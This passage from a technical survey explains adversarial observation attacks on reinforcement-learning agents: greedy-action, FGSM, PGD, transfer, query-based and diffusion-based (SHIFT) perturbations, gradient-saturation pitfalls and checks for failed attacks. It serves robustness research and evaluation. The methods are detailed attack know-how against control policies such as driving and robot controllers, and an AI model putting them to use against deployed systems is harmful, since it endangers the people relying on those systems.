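where $\tilde{o}$ marks a frame that the attacker altered when it was new. After four steps every frame in memory carries a perturbation, but the attacker can no longer revise the older ones. This makes the attack weaker and more realistic, since it only requires control of what arrives from the camera.

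The attacker still has to compute $a^*$ from the true frames, so it needs to keep a clean copy of the last four. If it used the altered frames instead, the most probable action might already be a bad one, and lowering its probability could help the agent.

Hussenot and colleagues tested this early attack on Space Invaders, against DQN and its improved version, Rainbow. They attacked five trained networks of each kind for five episodes each. They matched budgets across norms as Huang and colleagues did, but measured $\varepsilon$ in grey levels. A budget of 0.1 cut the return by more than half, and 0.2 reduced the agents to the level of random play. Random noise with the same limit did much less damage.

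Computing a new perturbation for every frame may be too slow for a real attacker. An alternative is a constant mask, a single perturbation that the attacker computes by averaging the gradients over the frames of one clean episode and then applies throughout later episodes. With an $\ell_2$ budget, a mask with $\varepsilon = 1$ reduced Rainbow to random play, and a mask with $\varepsilon \approx 2$ did the same to DQN. The mask needs roughly five to ten times the budget of the per-frame attack, but no computation during the game. Masks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget were ineffective, possibly because they cannot concentrate on the few pixels that matter in most frames, as an $\ell_2$ mask can.

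Hussenot and colleagues also steered DQN towards the actions that Rainbow would take. With a budget of 2.7 grey levels, they could make even an untrained network choose Rainbow's action more than 90% of the time. This means that a ball of under three grey levels around almost any frame contained inputs that led to whichever action the attacker wanted.

### What the attacker knows

Attacks usually assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute gradients through it. This assumption is still common in new work. For example, *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn a model of their environment, combines an $\ell_\infty$ ball with full access to parameters, gradients and internal representations. White-box access suits a defender who wants to find the worst case, but few outsiders would have it.

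An attacker without the victim's weights can train a separate policy on the same task, compute the perturbation against that policy, and hope that it also works on the victim. Huang and colleagues tested two versions. In one, the attacker knows the victim's training algorithm and architecture but not its random starting weights. In the other, the attacker doesn't know the algorithm either. The attack was weaker the less the attacker knew, but in most games it lowered the score considerably even when the two policies were trained with different algorithms.

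Perturbations with an $\ell_1$ budget transferred almost without loss for most combinations of game and algorithm. They change a few pixels by a lot, which can create something like a fake ball in Pong. Any competent policy would probably react to a second ball, whereas a faint pattern over the whole image may exploit a quirk of one network.

With query access, the attacker can send observations to the policy and see its outputs. If the output includes the action probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by slightly changing one input value at a time. At two queries per value, this takes 34 queries for Walker2d's 17 inputs and 56,448 for a stack of Atari frames. If the policy returns only a sampled action, the attacker must also estimate each probability by sampling repeatedly. Estimating a probability near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,500 samples.

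Fan and colleagues' attacker makes no queries. It has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour by the controller and a copy of the task to practise on. The attacker tries to cause safety violations, such as speeding or leaving a corridor.

1. The attacker trains its own policy on the task, along with a score that separates the states in the recordings from the states its own policy reaches. A high score suggests that a state is unsafe.
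2. From the recordings, the attacker also learns to predict the next observation from the current one and the action.
3. At each step of the attack, the attacker searches the $\ell_\infty$ ball for the perturbation that would lead its own policy to the highest-scoring next state.
4. The real controller receives that perturbed observation.

Fan and colleagues tested the attack on four car and drone tasks and a driving simulator, with three budgets each. It caused more violations than random perturbations in 12 of the 15 cases. In 7 of them it also beat attacks that used the victim's own critics. On one car task, the average safety cost per episode rose from 0.10 to 256.62 at the largest budget. Recordings of another safe policy for the same task worked about as well as recordings of the victim.

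They then attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track, and it left the track in 17 of 19 runs, compared with none of 5 under random perturbations and none of 20 without an attack. The attacker altered the 130 numbers that the perception software passed to the policy, rather than the camera image, so the test assumes the attacker has already broken into that software.

The robot experiment is also relevant to the greedy-action attack, because Fan and colleagues tested two attacks that only push the action away from its original value. With gradients from the attacker's own policy, these attacks sent the robot off the track in 10 of 25 runs. With the victim's gradients, one of them succeeded in all 5 runs, as did the safety-directed attack. An attacker who knows the victim's network may not need to know which actions are harmful, but knowing this seems to help when the perturbation has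 to transfer from another policy.

### Perturbations outside the ball

A small norm ball is supposed to contain the changes an observer would overlook. Sun, Liu and colleagues argue that, for images, it leaves out the most dangerous of these. In their driving example, adding noise of 15/255 across the picture still leaves the pedestrians visible on the crosswalk. Removing a pedestrian changes some pixels by far more than 15 grey levels, but the result can look natural.

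The SHIFT attack uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image step by step. The attacker trains it on clean episodes to generate a plausible next frame from the preceding frames and actions. During the attack, a critic steers generation towards images that make the agent choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state. A second network, trained to reconstruct normal frames, steers generation away from unrealistic images.

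SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O bases each image on the true history. It might, for example, erase a pedestrian from an otherwise accurate scene, though the sudden disappearance could reveal the attack. SHIFT-I bases each image on the false history the agent has already received, so the agent may see a consistent sequence in which the car has already passed the crosswalk. A single look at the true scene would reveal this attack.

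Most of the experiments attack DQN agents, but two attack PPO agents: Highway, a driving task with continuous actions, and Pong. The table gives average returns with and without DMBP, a defense that uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the true observation. The norm-bounded attack is MAD on Highway and PGD with a budget of 1/255 on Pong.

| Attack at every step | Highway | Highway with DMBP | Pong | Pong with DMBP |
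|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 22.5 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Inside the ball | 2.7 | 16.8 | −21.0 | 20.8 |
| SHIFT-O | 2.0 | 4.4 | −21.0 | −12.3 |
| SHIFT-I | 0.84 | 2.54 | −21.0 | −20.0 |

Perturbations outside the norm ball gain the attacker little against undefended PPO, since ordinary norm-bounded attacks already ruin the agent's performance. They help more against the defended agent, because the defense removes faint noise but would not be expected to remove a realistic object. The Pong comparison somewhat understates how well norm-bounded attacks work, because a budget of 1/255 is very small.

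A test on the game Freeway included larger budgets and the greedy-action attack. The victim was a DQN agent with another diffusion-based defense. With a budget of 15/255, the greedy-action attack changed the agent's action in 7.3% of steps, and the agent's return was 29.4. SHIFT-I changed the action in 51.4% of steps, and the return was 10.6.

SHIFT differs from the greedy-action attack in both its objective and its constraint, so this comparison alone can't show which difference matters more. But a planned attack, trained to minimise the return inside the same ball, still left a return of 29.0, so the ball seems to be what mainly limits attacks on this defense.

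Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, had already gone outside the norm ball with much simpler methods: changing brightness and contrast, blurring, rotating, shifting or tilting the image, and adding compression artefacts. Korkmaz calls these directions policy-independent because computing them requires no knowledge of the network. Shifting an image by one pixel can change the pixels along a sharp edge by the full brightness range, so the shifted image can be far outside a small $\ell_\infty$ ball even if a viewer hardly notices the change.

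On five Atari games, changes such as rotating the image or altering its brightness and contrast hurt DQN agents about as much as an optimised attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that flips the action. But in JamesBond, the optimised attack removed 45% of the score, while a change in brightness and contrast removed 91%. Most of the altered images were also closer to the originals than the optimised attack's images were, on a measure of perceived similarity. The strength of each change varied by game. The rotation, for example, was 1.4 degrees in BankHeist and 5 degrees in TimePilot, so an attacker would probably need some feedback from the game to choose the strength.

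Korkmaz also found that training against perturbations in the ball can make an agent more fragile outside it. Moderate changes in brightness destroyed the performance of an agent trained this way but barely affected an ordinary one. The reverse can also happen. Blurring lowered an ordinary BankHeist agent's score by 98%, but lowered the score of one trained with Zhang and colleagues' method by less than 1%.

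Sun, Liu and colleagues later tested Korkmaz's changes against DMBP. In Pong, a one-degree rotation cut an undefended DQN's score to −20, but an agent defended by DMBP still scored 14.6. After they retrained the diffusion model on randomly rotated images, the defended agent scored 20 even with a three-degree rotation. They also dispute that the larger rotations are imperceptible.

### Reasons to keep the ball

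Anyone can check whether a perturbation is in a norm ball by subtracting the original observation from the perturbed one. Two laboratories that report the same norm, budget and units have therefore tested the same set of perturbations. SHIFT's constraint is much harder to check. Sun, Liu and colleagues define a realistic state as one close to some state that the environment can produce, but nobody can list all such states for a complex game. They rely instead on a trained network's error, and another laboratory's network would give a different boundary.

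Some defenses also need the ball. The agent that Venkatesh and colleagues study knows $\varepsilon$, so it can list the true states that could have produced an observation and choose the action with the best worst case. Without a limit on the perturbation, the list would include every state. Their 2026 paper limits attacks to the ball and excludes SHIFT-style attacks from its scope. Certificates also depend on a defined set of perturbations.

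The objection to the norm ball is also mainly about images and the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Each number in a robot's state vector has a direct physical meaning, so even a small perturbation changes the physical state the agent observes. In images, an $\ell_1$ ball can include perturbations that change the meaning. If the ball in Pong covers four pixels, moving it changes at most eight pixels, for a total $\ell_1$ change of at most 8. On a single frame of 7,056 pixels, this fits a matched budget of $\varepsilon \approx 0.0011$.

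An $\ell_\infty$ ball in physical units is a reasonable model of bounded sensor error for a PPO policy that reads joint angles. If the policy reads images instead, a good result inside a small $\ell_\infty$ ball is little evidence that it would withstand an attacker who can redraw part of the scene.

### Soft constraints for Gaussian error

A hard limit is a poor model of some kinds of error, such as Gaussian sensor noise, which is usually small but has no maximum. For Walker2d's 17 inputs, an $\ell_\infty$ ball with a radius of two standard deviations would exclude more than half of all noise samples. A radius of four would contain nearly all of them, but the adversary could then push all 17 inputs to four standard deviations at once, which would practically never happen by chance.

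Nakanishi and colleagues replace the limit with a penalty. The attacker chooses a distribution $\nu$ over attacked observations $\tilde{s}$ and pays for departing from the expected noise distribution $p$:

$$\min_\nu \; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{s}\sim\nu,\; a\sim\pi(\cdot|\tilde{s})}\left[Q(s,a)\right] + \alpha\, D_{KL}(\nu\,\|\,p)$$

The solution reweights the noise towards harmful samples:

$$\nu^*(\tilde{s}|s) \propto p(\tilde{s}|s)\,\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\tilde{s})}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right)$$

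With a large $\alpha$, the attack is little more than random noise. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the attacker picks the worst observation that the noise can produce. If the noise distribution $p$ is uniform over a norm ball, this observation is the usual worst case in the ball, so the hard constraint is a special case.

The same method works for the greedy-action objective, with $\pi(a^*|\tilde{s})$ in place of the expected Q-value. Suppose the car's probability of steering left is 0.75, 0.70 and 0.40 under three equally likely noise samples. The attacker chooses the third sample 41% of the time with $\alpha = 1$, slightly more than chance, and 93% of the time with $\alpha = 0.1$.

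In practice, Nakanishi and colleagues drew 64 noise samples and chose among them with these weights. They attacked agents trained with soft actor-critic, another algorithm for stochastic policies, on four MuJoCo tasks. The returns of ordinary agents dropped sharply as $\alpha$ approached zero.

Even so, the worst of 64 samples is far from the worst case in a ball. In the earlier example of a sum with equal weights, the worst of 64 Gaussian samples reaches about 2.3 standard deviations in the harmful direction, while an adversary who can move every input by one standard deviation reaches $\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations. Withstanding the sampled attack shows that an agent can handle unlucky noise, but a deliberate attacker could still defeat it.

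## Computing the perturbation for discrete actions

An attacker with white-box access can follow the gradient of the greedy action's probability downhill inside the norm ball:

1. Run the policy on the clean state $s$ and record the greedy action $a^*$, which stays fixed for the whole search.
2. Choose a starting perturbation $\delta$, either zero or a random point in the ball.
3. Compute the loss $L(\delta) = -\log \pi(a^*|s+\delta)$ and its gradient $g$ with respect to the input.
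4. Move $\delta$ a short distance in a direction that raises the loss.
5. If $\delta$ has left the ball, move it back to the nearest point inside, and clip the attacked observation to the valid range.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, recording $\pi(a^*|s+\delta)$ each time, and use the $\delta$ with the lowest value.

The last step matters because fixed-size steps can overshoot, which sometimes makes the final point worse than an earlier one. If the attacker also includes $\delta = 0$ among the candidates, the attack can never raise the probability of the greedy action.

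### The gradient of a softmax policy

For a softmax policy with scores $z_b$, the log-probability of the greedy action is $z_{a^*} - \log \sum_b e^{z_b}$. Differentiating this and changing the sign gives

$$g = \sum_b \pi(b|s+\delta)\,\nabla z_b - \nabla z_{a^*} = \sum_{b \ne a^*} \pi(b|s+\delta)\,(\nabla z_b - \nabla z_{a^*}).$$

The gradient is a weighted sum over the actions other than the greedy action $a^*$. Each term is the direction that raises one action's score relative to that of $a^*$, weighted by that action's current probability. The attack therefore pushes the policy mainly towards the most likely of these actions. The weights add up to $1-\pi(a^*|s+\delta)$, so the gradient becomes very small when the policy is nearly certain to choose $a^*$.

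In the three-action example, the score gradients are the rows of $W$, and the rivals have probabilities of 0.376 and 0.062:

$$g = 0.376\,(-2, 2) + 0.062\,(-3, -1) \approx (-0.94, 0.69)$$

The gradient of $\log \pi(a^*|s)$ is about $(0.94, -0.69)$, so the attacker can reduce $\pi(a^*|s)$ by lowering the first input and raising the second.

Minimising the probability instead of its logarithm has the same solution, but the gradient has a different length:

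$$\nabla \pi(a^*|s+\delta) = \pi(a^*|s+\delta)\,\nabla \log \pi(a^*|s+\delta)$$

The gradients of the action's probability and of its logarithm point the same way, so methods that ignore the gradient's length, such as FGSM and PGD, take identical steps with either. The choice does affect an optimiser whose steps scale with the gradient. At a probability of 0.001, the gradient of the probability is a thousand times smaller than that of the logarithm, so a search that uses it nearly stops. This matters little against an agent that samples its actions, because the attacker could lower the probability by at most another 0.001.

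### One step with FGSM

FGSM treats the loss as a linear function, $L(\delta) \approx L(0) + g \cdot \delta$, and jumps to the point in the ball where this approximation is largest. Huang and colleagues give the solution for three norms, with the matched budgets described earlier:

| Norm and budget | Perturbation | In the three-action example |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ | $(-\varepsilon, +\varepsilon)$ |
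| $\ell_2$, $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ | $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\; g / \|g\|_2$ | $(-1.14\varepsilon, +0.84\varepsilon)$ |
| $\ell_1$, $\varepsilon d$ | Whole budget on the inputs with the largest $|g_i|$ | $(-2\varepsilon, 0)$ |

On an image, the $\ell_1$ attacker turns the most influential pixel black or white, then the next one, until the budget runs out. In the three-action example with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ steps both lower the probability of action 1 from 0.561 to about 0.515, and the $\ell_1$ step lowers it to 0.508.

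In this example, the $\ell_\infty$ step reaches the exact minimiser found earlier because both components of the gradient keep their signs throughout the ball at every budget up to 0.20.

Other policies have no such guarantee, even if their scores are linear. Take a policy with one input $x$ and scores of $0$, $x-1$ and $-4x-3$. At $x = 0$, the first action has a probability of 0.71. The gradient shows that raising $x$ lowers this probability, because the second action is more likely than the third. With a budget of 1, FGSM therefore moves to $x = 1$, where the first action's probability is 0.50. At $x = -1$ it would be only 0.26, because the third action's score rises four times as fast when $x$ falls as the second's does when $x$ rises. In a deep network the scores are also nonlinear, so the lowest probability need not lie at a corner of the allowed region. FGSM often works anyway, which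 Huang and colleagues explain by saying that deep networks tend to be linear over surprisingly large regions.

### Many steps with PGD

PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the update is

$$\delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(\delta_k)),\, -\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the attacker moves a distance $\alpha$ along $g/\|g\|_2$ and shrinks $\delta$ to length $\varepsilon$ if it has become longer.

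*Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Wang, 2022) runs the greedy-action attack against PPO agents on Atari games. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attacks agents that steer simulated cars. *CIVA* uses PGD to lower a critic's estimate rather than an action's probability, but the search works the same way.

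| Source | Budget $\varepsilon$ | Step $\alpha$ | Steps | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | 4/255 | $\varepsilon/2$ | 7 | $3.5\varepsilon$ |
| *CIVA* | 24/255 | $\varepsilon/4$ on average | 8 | $2\varepsilon$ |
| Duan and colleagues | 0.1 | about $\varepsilon/13$ | 50 or 100 | $3.9\varepsilon$ or $7.8\varepsilon$ |

A sensible minimum for the total distance is $2\varepsilon$, the width of the ball, because a search that starts at one edge may need to reach the other. Smaller steps follow a curved loss more closely, but covering the same distance then takes more of them, each requiring a forward and backward pass through the network.

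A mistake in the projection can make an attack look stronger than it is. The pseudocode of Duan and colleagues adds the clipped perturbation to the attacked observation instead of the clean one. This is probably a misprint, but code that followed it literally would enlarge the perturbation instead of confining it to the ball. Measuring the size of the final $\delta$ catches such errors.

Taking more gradient steps usually strengthens the attack, but sometimes only slightly. In Hussenot and colleagues' Space Invaders tests, a single step already worked well against DQN and Rainbow. An iterated attack with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, was more effective.

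### Very confident policies

Confidence can break the attack through rounding. Define the margin of the greedy action as

$$m = z_{a^*} - \log \sum_{b \ne a^*} e^{z_b} = \ln \frac{\pi(a^*)}{1-\pi(a^*)},$$

so that the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ to 1 gives exactly 1. Once $m$ exceeds 16.6, $e^{-m}$ is below this limit, and the computed loss is exactly 0.

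The gradient does not vanish at the same point. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, show that standard software rounds only one part of it to zero, the part for the largest score. The parts for the other scores stay accurate until the margin reaches about 88. What the attacker gets is therefore

$$\tilde{g} = \sum_{b \ne a^*} \pi(b|s+\delta)\,\nabla z_b,$$

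which lacks the term that would lower the greedy action's own score.

Earlier papers describe the failure more simply. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) attributes zero gradients to any prediction that rounds to 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives the same explanation for why several attacks failed on networks trained to produce extreme scores, such as $-100$. The whole gradient can round to zero at gaps that large, but at gaps between 16.6 and 88 the attacker gets a skewed gradient, which is harder to notice.

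Multiplying all the weights of the three-action policy by 50 leaves its greedy action unchanged in every state, and a flip still needs a budget just above 0.10. But the scores at the clean state become 60, 40 and $-50$, a margin of 20. The true gradient points along $(-1, +1)$, but the computed one points along $(0, +1)$ because action 2's score does not depend on $s_1$ and action 3's probability is too small to represent. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, FGSM therefore raises $s_2$ and leaves $s_1$ unchanged. The top two scores become 60 and 55, and action 1 keeps a probability of 0.993. The correct step would have changed the scores to 45 and 55, flipping the greedy action. PGD with steps of $\varepsilon/4$ recovers here because its first step reduces the margin to 16.25, where the computed gradient regains its $s_1$ component.

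At lower precision, the problem can also occur in ordinary policies. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, Barron and colleagues put the threshold at a margin of about 5.5, which corresponds to a greedy-action probability of only 0.996. In 64-bit arithmetic, the threshold is 36.7.

The remedy is to minimise the margin $m$, computed directly from the scores. Since $\pi(a^*) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ increases with $m$, the perturbation that minimises the margin also minimises the probability of the greedy action. The gradient of $-m$ is the original gradient divided by $1-\pi(a^*)$, so it has the same direction but doesn't shrink as the policy becomes certain.

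A more common choice is the margin loss, also known as the Carlini–Wagner loss. It is the gap between the strongest rival and the greedy action from earlier, computed on the scores instead of the probabilities:

$$\max_{b \ne a^*} z_b - z_{a^*}$$

With $K$ actions, the margin loss differs from $-m$ by at most $\ln(K-1)$, which is about 2.8 for the 18 Atari actions. Against an agent that samples its actions, $-m$ is the better choice, because the margin loss counts only the most likely alternative to the greedy action and ignores the probability of the others.

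Dividing all the scores by a constant can also fix vanishing gradients. In one test in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), nearly every entry of an image classifier's gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective until the scores were rescaled. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets the constant at each step from the gap between the top two scores. This version beat both plain cross-entropy and the margin loss on three image datasets. However, rescaling changes the temperature, so with three or more actions it can change which perturbation is best.

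DQN agents need particular care because their Q-values scale with the rewards. A gap of 20 between the best action and the rest is enough to saturate a softmax with a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature helps the attacker find flips but makes saturation worse. At a temperature of 0.1, a gap of 2 has the same effect. The margin loss on the Q-values avoids both problems.

### Moving targets and flat starting points

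Recomputing $a^*$ during the search makes the attack hover around the decision boundary. Sampling actions causes a related problem. Duan and colleagues describe a form of PGD that samples a new action from the attacked policy at every step and pushes it away from an action sampled from the clean policy. Each gradient then depends on a random draw, so successive steps can partly undo one another.

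In their tests, 50 steps of this PGD attack did less damage than a single FGSM step on all three tasks. When the task was driving to a goal, for example, the average reward was 26.0 without an attack, 23.1 under FGSM and 24.6 under PGD. These agents had continuous actions, so sampling may not be the only reason PGD did less damage. With discrete actions, the attacker doesn't need to sample, because the network outputs the probability of every action and the attacker can differentiate these probabilities directly.

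The greedy-action search can start at $\delta = 0$, but the MAD attack cannot, because its gradient is zero there. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to its starting point.

Rounding error can hide the mistake of starting the MAD attack at $\delta = 0$, where the clean and perturbed scores are equal. Barron and colleagues show that when two sets of scores are equal, standard software can return a tiny nonzero gradient even though the true gradient is zero. A sign step turns this error into a full-sized step in an arbitrary direction, which acts as a random start. This may be why the MAD attack in *CIVA* still cut an agent's Pong score from 21 to 7, even though its pseudocode starts at the clean image.

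### Checking an attack that fails

If the probability of the greedy action hardly falls, either the policy is robust or the search has missed a better perturbation. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, show that a failed search can be misleading. They trained the same image classifier once with supervised learning and once with a policy gradient that rewarded correct answers. A 250-step PGD attack reduced the supervised classifier's accuracy to 5%, while the policy-gradient classifier's accuracy was still 56%.

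Most of that advantage came from the attack's failure to find harmful perturbations. When Zou and colleagues computed perturbations on the supervised classifier and applied them to the one trained by policy gradient, the latter's accuracy fell to 8%. The policy-gradient classifier's own gradients did not lead to such perturbations, and they often pointed in nearly unrelated or even opposite directions from one PGD step to the next. Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients, left the two classifiers with almost the same accuracy, about 12%.

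PPO also trains by policy gradient, so its agents might show the same effect, although Zou and colleagues did not test agents that make a series of decisions. Several checks can expose a failed search:

- Take more steps. Zhang and colleagues attacked their most robust DQN agents with 10 steps and then with 50, and the returns did not fall any further. On the game BankHeist, for example, they were 1232 and 1235.
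- Restart from random points and keep the best result. In the one-input example above, PGD from $x = 0$ always ends at the wrong edge. A random start has a 44% chance of reaching the right one, and five random starts have a 94% chance of reaching it at least once.
- Increase $\varepsilon$. A larger ball contains the smaller one, so the true minimum can't rise. If the attack finds a higher probability with a larger budget, the search has failed.
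- Compare with random noise of the same size, using as many samples as the attack has steps. An attack that can't beat the best of these samples is not getting useful information from the gradient.
- Change the loss or the source of the gradient. If the margin loss, 64-bit arithmetic or a perturbation computed on another policy gives a lower probability, the original result was too optimistic.
- Run the code on a policy with a known answer. For the three-action policy, a budget of 0.20 should give 0.376.

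These checks work best on $\pi(a^*|s+\delta)$ in a fixed set of states rather than on returns, which vary between episodes and depend on which action replaces the greedy one.

Restarts seem to matter for PPO. Wang ran PGD from 50 random points in each of 50,000 states, using a related loss. For ordinary PPO agents, different starting points often led to very different action distributions, even at the end of training.

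An attack can fail because no allowed perturbation changes the greedy action. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* uses a network in which no score can change by more than the largest change to any input. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can therefore lower the top score by at most $\varepsilon$ and raise any other score by at most $\varepsilon$. If the top score leads by more than $2\varepsilon$, the greedy action cannot change.

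### The 2017 Atari experiments and later tests

Huang and colleagues attacked agents on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO, the forerunner of PPO) and A3C, which runs many copies of the agent in parallel. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights, attacked up to three of the best, and averaged each result over ten episodes. Every attack used a single FGSM step.

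An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.001 was enough to cause the drops of 50% or more described earlier. DQN agents were more vulnerable than the others, especially to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

The difference between algorithms is hard to interpret. The DQN agents always took their top action, while TRPO and A3C produced stochastic policies, which may still sample the right action after an attack changes the top one. One FGSM step may also have missed stronger perturbations of the TRPO and A3C policies, as PGD did with Zou and colleagues' classifiers.

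Later tests used several steps and larger budgets. Wang's PPO agents, attacked with seven steps and a budget of 4/255, about 16 times as large as 0.001, had these average returns over 2,500 episodes:

| Game | No attack | Random noise | Greedy-action attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 99.4 | 98.7 | 11.2 |
| Space Invaders | 2836 | 2846 | 133 |
| Carnival | 4387 | 4389 | 766 |

Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the damage came from the direction of the perturbation.

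Zhang and colleagues attacked ordinary DQN agents with ten PGD steps and a budget of 1/255, or one grey level per pixel. The average score fell from 21 to −21 on Pong, the lowest possible, from 34 to 0 on Freeway, and from 1308 to 56 on BankHeist. In the SHIFT experiments described earlier, PGD with the same budget also took a PPO agent from 21 to −21 on Pong. Although both kinds of agent fail on Pong at this budget, DQN agents may still fail at smaller budgets than agents with stochastic policies.

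## Adapting the attack to continuous actions

A Gaussian policy samples actions from a continuous distribution, so the probability of any exact action is always zero. If $\pi$ denotes a probability, the attacker therefore can't reduce $\pi(a^*|s+\delta)$. The attacker can instead lower the probability density at the greedy action $a^*$, or the probability of a small region around it.

Density is probability per unit of action, so its value depends on the units. If a policy sets a joint angle with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, the density at its mean is about 4.0 per radian, or 0.07 per degree. The ratio of the attacked density to the clean density at $a^*$ is the same in both units, because the conversion factor cancels. An evaluator should therefore report the ratio.

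A region gives a true probability, such as the chance that the steering angle stays within one degree of the intended one. But someone has to choose the region's size and, when the action controls several motors, its shape.

### The Gaussian form of the objective

For a robot with $k$ motors, the network computes a vector of means $\mu(s)$, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes the noise. Suppose that $\Sigma$ is the same in every state. The greedy action is $a^* = \mu(s)$, and the attack shifts the mean by $\Delta = \mu(s+\delta) - \mu(s)$. The density at the greedy action is then

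$$\pi(a^*|s+\delta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^k |\Sigma|}} \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2} D^2\right), \qquad D^2 = \Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta.$$

The perturbation affects only $D$, so minimising the density means maximising $D$. If the motors' noise is independent, $D^2$ is the sum of $(\Delta_i/\sigma_i)^2$. With one motor, $D$ is the number of standard deviations by which the mean has moved.

Zhang and colleagues reached the same objective by another route. They proved that the return an attacker can destroy is at most a constant times the largest total variation distance between the clean and attacked policies. They then bounded total variation by the KL divergence, using the inequality given earlier. For two Gaussians, the divergence is

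$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ln\frac{|\Sigma'|}{|\Sigma|} + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma'^{-1}\Sigma) + \Delta^\top \Sigma'^{-1}\Delta - k\right),$$

where $\Sigma'$ is the covariance at the attacked observation. If $\Sigma' = \Sigma$, the logarithm is zero and the trace equals $k$, which leaves $\tfrac{1}{2}D^2$. Maximising this is the MAD attack for PPO. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses the same reduction for another purpose, to measure how differently two networks act in a set of recorded states.

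The theorem only partly justifies the attack. It guarantees that a small change in the action distribution causes a small loss, but a large change may cause no loss.

The Bhattacharyya distance between two Gaussians is

$$D_B = \tfrac{1}{8}\Delta^\top \bar\Sigma^{-1}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{|\bar\Sigma|}{\sqrt{|\Sigma||\Sigma'|}}, \qquad \bar\Sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Sigma+\Sigma').$$

With equal covariances the second term vanishes. The measures then line up as

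$$-\ln\frac{\pi(a^*|s+\delta)}{\pi(a^*|s)} = D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}D^2, \qquad D_B = \tfrac{1}{8}D^2, \qquad D_{TV} = 2\Phi(D/2)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. All of them increase with $D$, so the same perturbation maximises them all. With discrete actions, the MAD attack could choose a perturbation that made the greedy action more likely. That can't happen here.

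The equivalence also holds for the probability of a region around the old mean if the region has the same shape as the Gaussian's contours. With a different shape, such as a box that allows the same error in every motor, the attacker may choose a different perturbation.

Dividing by $\sigma_i$ affects which motor the attack targets. Suppose two motors have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, and the attacker can shift either the first mean by 0.2 or the second by 0.6. The first shift gives $D = 2$ and the second $D = 1.2$, so the attacker chooses the first, although it is smaller. This makes some sense against an agent that samples its actions, because the second motor's noise partly hides the larger shift. But if the agent always takes its mean action, $\sigma$ doesn't affect its actions, and dividing by it is at best a guess about which motor needs more precision.

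$D$ also grows with the number of motors. If an attack shifts every mean by 0.6 standard deviations, the density at the greedy action falls to 84% of its clean value for one motor, but to 4.7% for a humanoid with 17. Density ratios are therefore a poor way to compare robots with different numbers of motors.

### A mean shift of 0.3

For example, suppose a policy has one input and one motor, with mean $\mu(s) = 2s$, and that the true state is $s = 0.5$ and the budget is $\varepsilon = 0.15$. The clean mean is 1.0, and the attacker can move it to 1.3 or 0.7. Both shifts are 0.3 in size, so they score equally under the objective. The table shows their effect for three values of $\sigma$.

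| $\sigma$ | $D$ | Density left at old mean | KL | Bhattacharyya | Total variation | Probability of acting within 0.1 of old mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 84% | 0.18 | 0.045 | 0.24 | 0.16 → 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.1% | 4.5 | 1.13 | 0.87 | 0.68 → 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 15 | about 0 | 112.5 | 28.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 |

At $\sigma = 0.5$, the agent's noise is larger than the shift, so any single action looks much as it did before. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the agent rarely acts near its old mean. But the network responds to the perturbation in the same way in every row, so an agent that always takes its mean action would behave identically in all of them.

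If training reduces $\sigma$, the KL divergence under attack rises even when the network's mean has become no more sensitive. KL divergence alone can therefore mislead comparisons between agents, or between different points in one agent's training. An evaluator should also report the shift in the mean action in the motor's units.

The last row is close to a deterministic policy. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, any nonzero shift drives the density ratio to 0, so the ratio, like total variation, can't tell a shift of 0.3 from one of 0.0001. But $\sigma^2 D^2$ always equals $\Delta^2$, so the best perturbation is the same for every $\sigma$. In the limit, the attacker solves

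$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \|\mu(s+\delta) - \mu(s)\|_2.$$

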